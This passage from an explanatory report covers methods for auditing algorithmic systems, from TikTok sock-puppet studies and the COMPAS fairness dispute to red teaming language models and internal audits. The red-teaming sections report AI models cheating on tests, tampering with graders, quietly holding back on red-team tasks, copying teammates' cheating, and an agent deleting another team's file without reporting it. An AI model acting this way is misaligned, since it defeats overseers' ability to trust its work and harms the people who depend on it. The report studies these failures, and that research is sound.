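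The main source of bias in this method is the test set. Buolamwini and Gebru used portraits of politicians facing the camera, which are easy to classify, and expected more errors on everyday pictures. Politicians also aren't typical customers. An API may also return different results from the company's website or app. *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a survey of these methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, points out that an outsider has to trust that the results match or check by other means.

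### Fake accounts and scraping

A social media feed depends on what the user has watched and liked, so a tester can't examine it by sending in isolated inputs. Testers usually use "sock puppets", fake accounts that a program runs as if they were people. The tester gives each account a history, records what the platform then recommends, and compares the recommendations across accounts.

*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) shows how much preparation this takes. The study used 25 accounts posing as users aged 22 to 25, each with an assigned political leaning. The researchers trained the accounts on left-leaning or right-leaning channels, which they had paired by popularity so that they would not mistake its effects for those of politics. They then looked at the videos TikTok recommended to check whether it had picked up each account's leaning. This check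 could have spoiled the experiment, because TikTok plays videos automatically and may count each one as watched. The program therefore requested a batch of recommendations, noted the first ten videos and closed the session before anything could play. It collected about 60 recommendations per account this way.

Without such a check, a finding of no difference is hard to interpret. Eticas ran nine TikTok accounts around the 2022 US midterm elections and assigned them positive, negative or neutral attitudes to migration and locations in cities of different political leanings. The accounts watched, liked and shared videos about migration. The 1,620 videos that TikTok recommended to them varied little and contained almost no political discussion of migration. Eticas concluded that TikTok personalises political content only weakly. Eticas may be right, but the results would look much the same if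 TikTok had spotted the accounts as bots, which Eticas lists as a danger of the method.

Unlike real people's accounts, fake accounts keep users' own habits out of the data, so a tester can see what the platform does by default, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes. It cites a study by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara that ran 120 accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most from the exposure X gave to posts from outside users' own networks. But a program that watches one kind of video all day only roughly imitates real people, who follow friends, lose interest and switch topics.

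Scraping uses a program to visit web pages and copy what they display, such as the order in which a site lists freelance workers, so it needs no invented person. Researchers have scraped the job platforms TaskRabbit and Fiverr to check whether workers' rankings correlated with race or gender. Because scraping only observes, information missing from the page can mislead researchers. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes one scraping study that had no data on workers' locations. A site may reasonably list nearby workers first, and in a segregated city that alone would produce a racial pattern. Pages often omit race too, so researchers have to infer it from photographs, which introduces errors. A small change to the site's layout can also break the program.

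### Data from real users

Testers can recruit real users instead of inventing them. Volunteers may install a browser extension that records what a platform shows them, or download their own data and donate it. Eticas regards this as the closest an outsider can get to users' real experience. But people who agree to install tracking software for research are unlikely to be typical. In 2021, the Ada Lovelace Institute knew of no such project that had worked on phones, where people do much of their browsing. Volunteers also use a platform in different ways, so it's hard to tell what caused any difference between their feeds.

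In a more controlled version, the volunteers follow instructions. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports a test of the grocery delivery app Instacart by two advocacy groups and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports. In September 2025, 437 volunteers in four cities took part in five experiments. Everyone in a session put the same products from the same store into their carts at the same time and took screenshots of the prices, as Gardner and Gedye (2026) explain in a presentation of the report. Nobody completed a purchase. About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price.

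Instacart told CBS (2025) that these were price tests like those retailers have long run in physical stores, and that they weren't "dynamic pricing" because prices never changed in real time. The company disputed the label but didn't deny that shoppers saw different prices. Fortune (2025) reported on 22 December that Instacart was ending the programme.

The design rules out differences in store, product or time as the explanation, but it doesn't show how Instacart decided who saw which price. The screenshots would show a spread of prices whether the company assigned them at random or charged more to people it expected to pay more. Consumers would probably feel very differently about these two practices. The 74% is a share of the products and stores the researchers picked, so it can't be applied to everything Instacart sells.

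### Records obtained by law: COMPAS

When a public body uses a system, the law may let outsiders see its actual decisions, which are better evidence than a simulation. The best-known case is ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, Northpointe's score for predicting reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, then matched them by name and date of birth to court records to see who had been arrested again within two years.

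COMPAS runs from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated 1 to 4 as low risk and everything above as higher risk, since Northpointe's own guide said that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervising agencies. For the main comparison it had two years of information on 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
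| Share of these wrongly rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Share of these wrongly rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Share of these who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did, white defendants were far more likely to have been rated low risk.

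Relying on records can introduce errors. Because of misspelt names and wrong birth dates, ProPublica matched people to the wrong file in about 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a more serious mistake. ProPublica had kept everyone it could follow for two years, plus anyone who had reoffended sooner, so people scored after 1 April 2014 stayed in the data only if they had been arrested again. This added 998 reoffenders who should have been left out and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

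The error has little effect on the headline finding. The 45% and 23% figures are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so extra reoffenders can't change them. The share of reoffenders wrongly rated low risk also hardly changed. The error did inflate the figures in the last row of the table, on which the company's defence relied.

Sometimes the available records cover only one kind of outcome. Eticas wanted to examine VioGén, which the Spanish police use to assess the danger to women who report violence by men. The interior ministry did not act on its requests for information, so Eticas used a public register of homicide victims. Such a register can reveal women who were killed after the system had rated their risk too low, but not how often the system rated risk too high, because it contains nobody who survived. Interviews with 31 women who had been through the system filled some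 of this gap, though the sample was too small for reliable percentages.

### How both sides of the COMPAS dispute could be right

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that its COMPAS score is racially biased. It argues that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who got one reoffended. Statisticians call this predictive parity. It is closely related to calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of reoffending whatever their race. Other critics of ProPublica showed that COMPAS is fairly well calibrated too.

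So ProPublica had asked how many of the people who didn't reoffend had been flagged, and Northpointe had asked how many of the people flagged went on to reoffend. It seems that a good score ought to satisfy both tests. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that it generally can't, using an equation that holds for any group:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

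Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only p differs on the right-hand side, so their false positive rates must differ too.

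In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. In each group, the score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who would not reoffend. In group B it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17% of the 700 who would not reoffend. Flags are equally accurate in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in group A.

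When base rates differ, a score with predictive parity can have equal error rates only if it never flags anyone wrongly or never catches any reoffender. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so such a score had to make unequal errors. Changing the threshold doesn't remove the imbalance. Some critics thought ProPublica had set it too low, but Chouldechova still found a substantial imbalance at the stricter threshold. Chouldechova also cites a parallel proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that covers calibration.

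The equation settles the arithmetic, but not which kind of equality a court should care about. If a higher score means that someone waits for trial in jail, the false positives are people who are jailed needlessly, and ProPublica's figures seem more relevant. But the obvious way to equalise the error rates is to set a different threshold for each race, and a judge would then have to read the same rating differently depending on the defendant's race.

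ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests, because no complete record of crimes exists. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the gap between the 51% and 39% base rates comes from policing. A score could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how dangerous Black defendants are. ProPublica cites a 2013 Canadian study that raised this possibility, but neither side had the data to resolve it.

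### What a finding leaves open

The tests of COMPAS and of the face analysis services established real disparities in the cases examined, and a serious attempt to explain away the figures failed in each case. Finding the cause was much harder. COMPAS scores are based on 137 questions, and as ProPublica wrote at the time, Northpointe disclosed the basics of its formula but not the calculations, so the public could not see what caused the disparity.

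ProPublica also examined the link between race and scores using a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. This result depends on how the analyst assumes those factors enter the score. The COMPAS score does not appear to change linearly with age, and an analysis that allows for this finds that the score does not necessarily depend on race. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which used public data to infer parts of the formula, disputes some of ProPublica's claims about the score's inner workings. It also suggests that the scores may often be miscomputed, which would be a separate problem. ProPublica's error rates don't depend on any of this, because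 it got them by counting.

A paired test gives better evidence about causes. If only the name differs and the answer changes, the name made the difference. But the test doesn't show why the model reacts to names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods pushed the models away from favouring white applicants, which fits the pattern, but they saw only the models' answers. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that darker skin might go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training photographs, which they could not inspect.

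It's also easy to read too much into a good result, because it covers only the groups tested. GPT-5.4-mini, the OpenAI model from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender in the résumé test, but Gao and colleagues made no comparison by age or disability. Several studies had examined how face analysis software performs on women and people of colour, but Eticas found that nobody had tested it on people with disabilities that affect the face. In a pilot study with public photographs, the software did significantly worse on people with Down syndrome at every task tried, from estimating age to recognising emotions.

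Findings also go out of date, sometimes quickly. All three companies in *Gender Shades* had released new versions with smaller gaps by the time of a follow-up a year later. An outsider usually can't choose which version is running and may not know that it has changed. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites research that found earlier TikTok audits hard to reproduce and their results short-lived. A tester can at least record the date and, where possible, the system's version.

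Outsiders also have to deal with the company's objections, some of which are likely to be correct. When Northpointe reviewed ProPublica's analysis, it found overlapping time periods in one of the datasets. ProPublica admitted the mistake, which affected four of 10,985 defendants and made no substantive difference. Critics could find such mistakes because ProPublica had published its data, which Barenstein and Chouldechova both used. Northpointe's formula did not get the same scrutiny. Publishing the data can lead to embarrassment, but it is probably the best answer an outsider has to the charge of having picked a convenient sample.

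That charge is sometimes fair. Outsiders don't take the company's money, but they can have interests of their own. Eticas worked with Taxi Project, which campaigns for taxi workers, to examine the pricing in Spain of Uber, Bolt and Cabify, which compete with taxis. Groundwork Collaborative is a progressive advocacy group. These interests don't make their measurements wrong, and screenshots of prices are hard to slant, but readers should want to see the method and the data, as they would if the company had done the work.

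### Legal risk and the case for a safe harbour

Outside testers may also break platforms' terms of service, which often ban fake accounts and automated data collection, two of the six methods. A company can close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract. Testers fear computer-misuse laws more, which legislators wrote with hackers in mind and which can carry criminal penalties.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer "without authorization", and researchers worried for years that violating a website's terms might count. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported in 2021 that a federal district court had ruled that testing for discrimination in breach of such terms does not violate the Act, and that the Supreme Court had then ruled the same way. The Supreme Court case, *Van Buren v. United States*, is less directly relevant because it concerned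 a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search. The court left open how far written terms can limit a person's access. The decision makes prosecution of a researcher less likely, but a company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's account.

The legal risk varies by country. The Ada Lovelace Institute raised similar concerns about Britain's Computer Misuse Act, and Eticas warns that scraping and fake accounts may be illegal in some places. Eticas does a legal check during planning, before it collects any data, and found TikTok's terms more restrictive than those of other large platforms. It advises that a test may have to wait if there is no lawful way to do it. The risk also depends on the method. Open-records requests use a right that the tester already has, and having volunteers record their own screens is legally safer than using bots. A legal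 department may therefore steer researchers towards methods that are easier to defend, even where a fake account would give better evidence.

A legal safe harbour would remove some of this risk. It is a promise, by a company or in a statute, that people who test a system in good faith and follow certain rules will not face legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI developers commit to protecting researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. Protection from suspension matters because software that blocks abusive users can't easily distinguish a researcher looking for dangerous answers from someone who wants them.

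A voluntary promise to protect good-faith testers is easy for a company to make and would help immediately. But the company can withdraw it and may get to decide what counts as good faith, and the promise can't bind prosecutors. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants legislation that supports testing by academics and civil society groups and lets online-safety regulators penalise platforms that actively disrupt it.

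The main difficulty is deciding whom to protect. A rule that allowed all scraping of public pages would also protect companies like Clearview AI, which built a face recognition tool for the police from photographs scraped from social media. Limiting protection to accredited academics would exclude the reporters who tested COMPAS and the volunteers who compared grocery prices. A rule based on conduct would probably work better. It could require all testers, whoever they work for, to collect only the personal data they need, store it securely and tell the company what they found.

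## Red teaming of language models

Much of the testing that a safe harbour would protect is red teaming. The name comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought "red teams" that played the enemy. Computer security specialists later borrowed it for staged break-ins. The term is less precise in AI, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2025 after a workshop on AI testing. In AI red teaming, people or other models most often write prompts intended to make a language model do something its developer has forbidden. When a prompt gets past the safeguards, testers call it a jailbreak.

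### One exercise from start to finish

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs such exercises with outside experts. Other companies' exercises differ in detail, but the sequence is fairly standard.

The company first chooses which harms to look for. Its staff consider what the new model might be able to do that the last one couldn't, which old problems might return, and who might use the model to cause harm, and to whom. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more priority to misleading and biased images. These choices are predictions, so the company may not assign anyone to test for a harm its staff didn't foresee, though outside experts can add to the list once they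 start work.

Red teams recruit testers with different skills. Some need to know the subject, because a biologist is needed to judge whether a model's plan for a biology experiment would work. OpenAI had scientists help to judge experimental plans from its o1 models. Others need to be skilled at getting a model to break its rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on the firm's original public contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

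The result of a red-teaming exercise can depend on how long it lasts. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, some open-source models failed within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but clever attackers could usually do it within about a day. A two-hour session might have found nothing wrong with the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

The company also decides which version of the model the testers get. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do and leaves time to act on the findings, but they may be out of date by release. The finished product, with its filters and user monitoring, is the most realistic target, but the public is already using it by then. Most versions in between have only some of the safeguards, so a jailbreak that works in testing might fail against the final product, or a feature added later might create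 a vulnerability that nobody tested for.

The testers then get instructions and access to the model. In an exploratory exercise they may try whatever they like, while a structured one assigns them a subject and an imagined attacker. Testers with API access can run scripts, and those using the ordinary product can see what customers will see.

A tester who searches by hand writes a prompt, reads the answer and adjusts the next attempt. In an automated search, another model writes the prompts, often with a classifier to sort the answers. OpenAI combines the two methods, with people finding some examples that work and a model producing many variations on them. Automation tries far more prompts, but it is probably better at varying a known attack than at noticing a new kind of harm. The attacking model may also hold back. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal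 Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour.

For each finding, the tester records the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, and how serious the harm is and why. Someone then has to decide which answers count as failures, and automatic grading can get this badly wrong. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked the work of 22 models on a set of hacking exercises that a program marks as passed when the model submits the right code. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average. But in 37.1% of those passes they had cheated, for example by finding a published solution online, so they solved only 26.1% of the exercises without cheating.

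Finally, the company fixes what it can and tests again. OpenAI's testers found a type of request that got past DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit images, and the company strengthened those defences before releasing the system. A proper retest repeats the original attack and close variations of it. It should also include some harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. OpenAI turns some findings into automated tests that it can run on later models to check whether old faults have returned.

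### Searching is not measuring

Red teamers drop attacks that fail and build on those that work. This finds faults efficiently, but the number found depends on the testers' skill and patience. Finding 40 jailbreaks in one model and 20 in another may only mean that the first model's testers worked harder. To measure a failure rate, testers must choose the prompts and define failure in advance, run every prompt and count all the results.

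Developers and researchers increasingly report an "attack success rate", the share of attacks that succeeded, and use it to rank models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these rankings have no sound basis, because researchers often don't say what the success rate is meant to estimate. The rate has a clear meaning only when researchers define success and specify the range of harmful requests and the limits on what the attacker may do. The paper likens careless use of these rates to a medical trial that compares the two-year survival of patients on a new drug with the three-year survival of patients on the old one.

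Researchers make a similar mistake when they count attempts differently. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of working each time, and each try is independent of the others. An attacker who gets ten tries succeeds with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Two studies could report success rates of 5% and 40% for the same attack on the same model if they allowed different numbers of tries. Readers can't convert one figure into the other without more information. For example, if the attack always works on one harmful request in 20 and never on the other 19, the success rate is 5% whether the attacker gets one try or ten.

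Which of these patterns applies can depend on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, the average success rate of a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more spread out. Two tests run at different temperatures can therefore produce similar success rates for a single try but very different ones for an attacker who keeps trying.

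The grader is another source of error. A program that looks for refusal phrases will count a polite, useless answer as a successful attack. A model can also do harm without breaking a rule about refusals, so even a precise measure of refusals may be a poor measure of safety. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) openly acknowledges this. When the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that people designed.

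### What a clean test rules out

Suppose testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from the way people really use a model, run each independently and see no failures. To find the highest failure rate that fits the result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, they ask what rate p would produce a clean run only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials without a failure. At that rate, a million uses would produce 3,000 failures, and a popular chatbot may reach a million uses very quickly. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

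This calculation assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to 0.3% ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so it does not apply to a thousand rewordings of the same ten questions, which reveal little more than the ten questions would.

The bound applies to the average failure rate over all prompts, so it offers no protection against someone who picks their prompts. If exactly one prompt in ten million makes a model give dangerous help, a random test of 1,000 prompts has about one chance in 10,000 of including it. An attacker who searches for that prompt and finds it can make the model fail every time, and can post the prompt online for others to use.

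The bound also doesn't cover a changed model. New training, new hidden instructions from the developer or a new tool, such as a web browser, creates a different system, so the count of clean trials restarts at zero. A small change probably leaves most behaviour unchanged, but the earlier trials can't be used to confirm that statistically.

The hardest case is when a model is used for work unlike the test, because its record on one kind of work can look very reassuring. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that marks the work. Models that almost never took the shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions, possibly because they could still solve the easier ones honestly.

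Agents can also behave differently in groups than they do alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated once they had seen a teammate do it. Among those that saw a cheat the checker had accepted, 94% cheated as well. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Finding no cheating in 1,000 agents tested one at a time would therefore have been a poor guide to how they behaved in groups. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so their test results may not reflect their behaviour in ordinary use.

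### Cheating rates in 25 scenarios

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes the results of 17 sets of safety tests. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Without attacking the agent, Gray Swan gives it a task in a setting where cheating is possible and counts the runs in which it cheats.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests in which Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, repeating each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

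Gray Swan has published cheating rates for 20 models. These are some of them:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
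| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the comparison is fairer than one between separate red-teaming exercises. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance, but the order of neighbouring models is much less informative. Faisal gives the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate in these scenarios could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra or of Gemini 4 Neon.

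The percentages also don't measure how often a model would cheat at work, because Gray Swan chose the 25 scenarios and nobody knows how common such situations are in an office. The score is an average over the scenarios, so a model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating about 20% of the time.

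Instructions can greatly change how often models cheat. Kouremetis gave the same 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises with three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with no warning and in 8.5% when given a list of banned behaviours and threatened with automatic failure, though four models cheated more after a warning. A buyer would therefore need to know which set of instructions is closer to their own.

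Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders can't check whether the scenarios are realistic or whether the grader was right. The company says it pays for its public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, including some that the tracker ranks.

### Thousands of attackers

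Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people compete for prizes by breaking models. It has held 19 since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million. The models are anonymous, so contestants can't target a company they dislike. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 for a contest in October 2026. Contestants had to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would come across, such as a web page. The contest took place in simulated environments, which Gray Swan monitored for signs that an agent was breaking out.

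The next contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The tracker lists 4,508 participants, who sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Among the 24 ranked models, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, succeeded even once. The 2.8% figure averages the results of this minority, some of whom presumably succeeded many times, with those of the majority who never did, so a different group of participants would change it even if the models stayed the same. It overstates the risk from ordinary users, who aren't trying to break anything, and understates the risk from a skilled attacker with a few hours to spend.

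Even the best result, GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.3%, means more than 600 successful attacks if the model received an average share of the messages, roughly 219,000. Some attacks may have repeated the same trick, so the number of separate weaknesses may be smaller.

Gray Swan takes attacks that succeed in the contests and runs a standard set of them against each new model, which is a sensible way to combine finding attacks with measuring resistance to them. But these attacks worked on earlier models, and developers have had time to prepare for them. A new model may do well on the test and still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried.

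Breaking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. A fall in successful attacks could therefore partly reflect a weaker pool of testers.

### The system around the model

A hospital chatbot that refuses every dangerous request and recognises every emergency testers describe can still harm patients if it forwards urgent messages to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends. Testers cannot find this fault by prompting the model, because the fault is in how the hospital handles the messages.

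*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on interviews with 26 people and observation of three public red-teaming events. The researchers found that testers mostly look for bad behaviour by prompting the model, whereas red teams in the military and computer security often also examine an organisation's habits and blind spots. They cite research on how normal, routine practices contributed to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They want AI red teams to ask how a company built a model and what will happen where people use it.

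They also object to the public's role. At the events they studied, people could attack a finished system but had no say in whether or how the company should build it. The company gets useful work from the participants, who learn something about AI in return.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a similar argument from a computer security perspective. They argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking but has narrowed, in AI, to a search for flaws in individual models. They propose one exercise that tests the model and another that covers the whole process of developing and using a system. The broader exercise would look for problems that arise from interactions between models, users and their surroundings.

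The best argument for ordinary prompting is that it finds failures no checklist anticipated. When OpenAI's testers talked to GPT-4o, a model that can converse aloud, it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which a compliance auditor probably would have had no criterion for. Ahmad and colleagues find outside testers most useful for models with new abilities, because reliable standard tests for those abilities don't exist yet.

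Both sides have a point, and they mostly don't contradict each other. The critics are right that a long list of fixed prompts is weak evidence about how a system will work in a hospital or a hiring department. Newer exercises test somewhat more than the model. An attack hidden in a web page, for example, tests the agent together with its tools and the material it reads. But these exercises still miss problems such as the unread inbox, and outsiders can seldom test a company's internal safeguards unless they work inside the company. *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh et al.) recommends combining red teaming with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. That seems more realistic than asking a red team to do everything, since a team with two weeks and a login will spend most of its time on the model.

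### What one attack proves

A successful attack proves that the tested version has a weakness under the conditions of the test. A good average score does not refute an attack that others can reproduce. However, the attack alone does not show how serious the weakness is. A model that gives forbidden advice may only be repeating a textbook, and CSET notes that how much a model helps a hacker also depends on the hacker's skill and the network under attack. An expert has to read the answer to judge whether the failure is dangerous.

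A failed attack proves only that one attacker, using one method for a limited time, did not succeed. The result is more informative if it includes how much an attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of what it would cost to make four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and failed with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would probably have to spend more on those two, but a state or a criminal group can spend far more than a tester.

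A retest can show that an old attack no longer works after a company's fix, but the underlying fault may remain. In Kouremetis's experiment, the warnings made models search the web for answers less, but the cheating shifted towards probing the test's own computers. A company that retested only for web searches would have overestimated how well its fix worked. In a stronger retest, the company brings in new attackers, tells them what it changed and pays them to get around it.

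## Internal assessment before release

A developer can bring in new attackers, retrain a model and test it again before the public uses it. Its staff can also look for problems much earlier than a red team does, while the product is still a proposal. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a procedure that begins at that stage. Most of them worked at Google, so they knew how product teams operate, and they warn that the work is "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

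### Five stages and their documents

The five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth.

During scoping, the auditors work out what the system is for and whom it might hurt, but they barely examine the system itself. The product team gives them the product requirements and the company's stated ethical principles. The auditors then write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment, which rates the severity of possible harms. The screening tool needs far more scrutiny than the photo booth because it could contribute to a child's death or break up a family, while the photo booth could annoy or exclude some customers.

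Mapping covers the people and decisions behind the system. The auditors interview engineers and managers, then produce a report on the interviews and a stakeholder map showing who did what. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard safety engineering document that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences. False alarms from the screening tool would overwhelm staff and might separate families, while missed cases would leave children in danger. How a team balances these errors is a value judgement, and Raji and colleagues want the auditors to record it as one.

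Next, the auditors collect the product team's records and tick them off on a checklist. The main ones are the datasheet, which describes where the training data came from and whom it covers, and the model card, which gives the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. For the smile detector, the datasheet would show that about 78% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger. If documents are missing, the auditors can have the team write them or write them themselves, but an explanation written months later is weaker evidence of why the team chose its data.

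In the testing stage, the auditors try to provoke the failures they have listed, in order of priority. They might show the smile detector faces designed to confuse it, or run varied family profiles through the screening tool to check whether it associates abuse with race or poverty. They then use the results to rate each failure as high, medium or low on a risk chart, based on its likelihood and severity.

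In the last stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to fix any problems. They put all the records in a design history file, an idea borrowed from the medical device industry, and base a summary report on it. In the example, the consultancy could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and go ahead with the product, but it might cancel the child abuse screening tool.

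The procedure covers documentation thoroughly but gives little guidance on when to stop. Engineers who learn that a classifier works less well for one group will want to know how small the gap has to be. Raji and colleagues hope the field will develop tolerances like those in safety engineering, but they don't propose any. They also admit that auditors who share the company's interests will struggle to stay objective, and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

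### Effective challenge in banks

US banks have long had a partial solution to the problem of employees judging their colleagues' work. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on checking the models banks use for tasks such as scoring borrowers and estimating losses. Its central idea was "effective challenge", which is critical review by people who understand the model well enough to find its flaws, gain nothing from its approval, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The reviewers were generally not the people who built or used the model. They examined its assumptions and data, and compared its predictions with what later happened.

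Raji and colleagues are more specific about documents, while SR 11-7 covered the reviewer's position in the organization more fully. That position matters because even an excellent report can be ignored if the reviewer has no influence. Bank reviewers can also compare a model's predictions with whether borrowers repaid their loans. AI developers often lack a comparable check, and nobody can test a forecast about a rare catastrophe that way.

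The regulators have since replaced SR 11-7. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced new joint guidance on 17 April 2026, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists SR 11-7 among several documents that the new guidance rescinded. RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, still emphasises "effective independent challenge".

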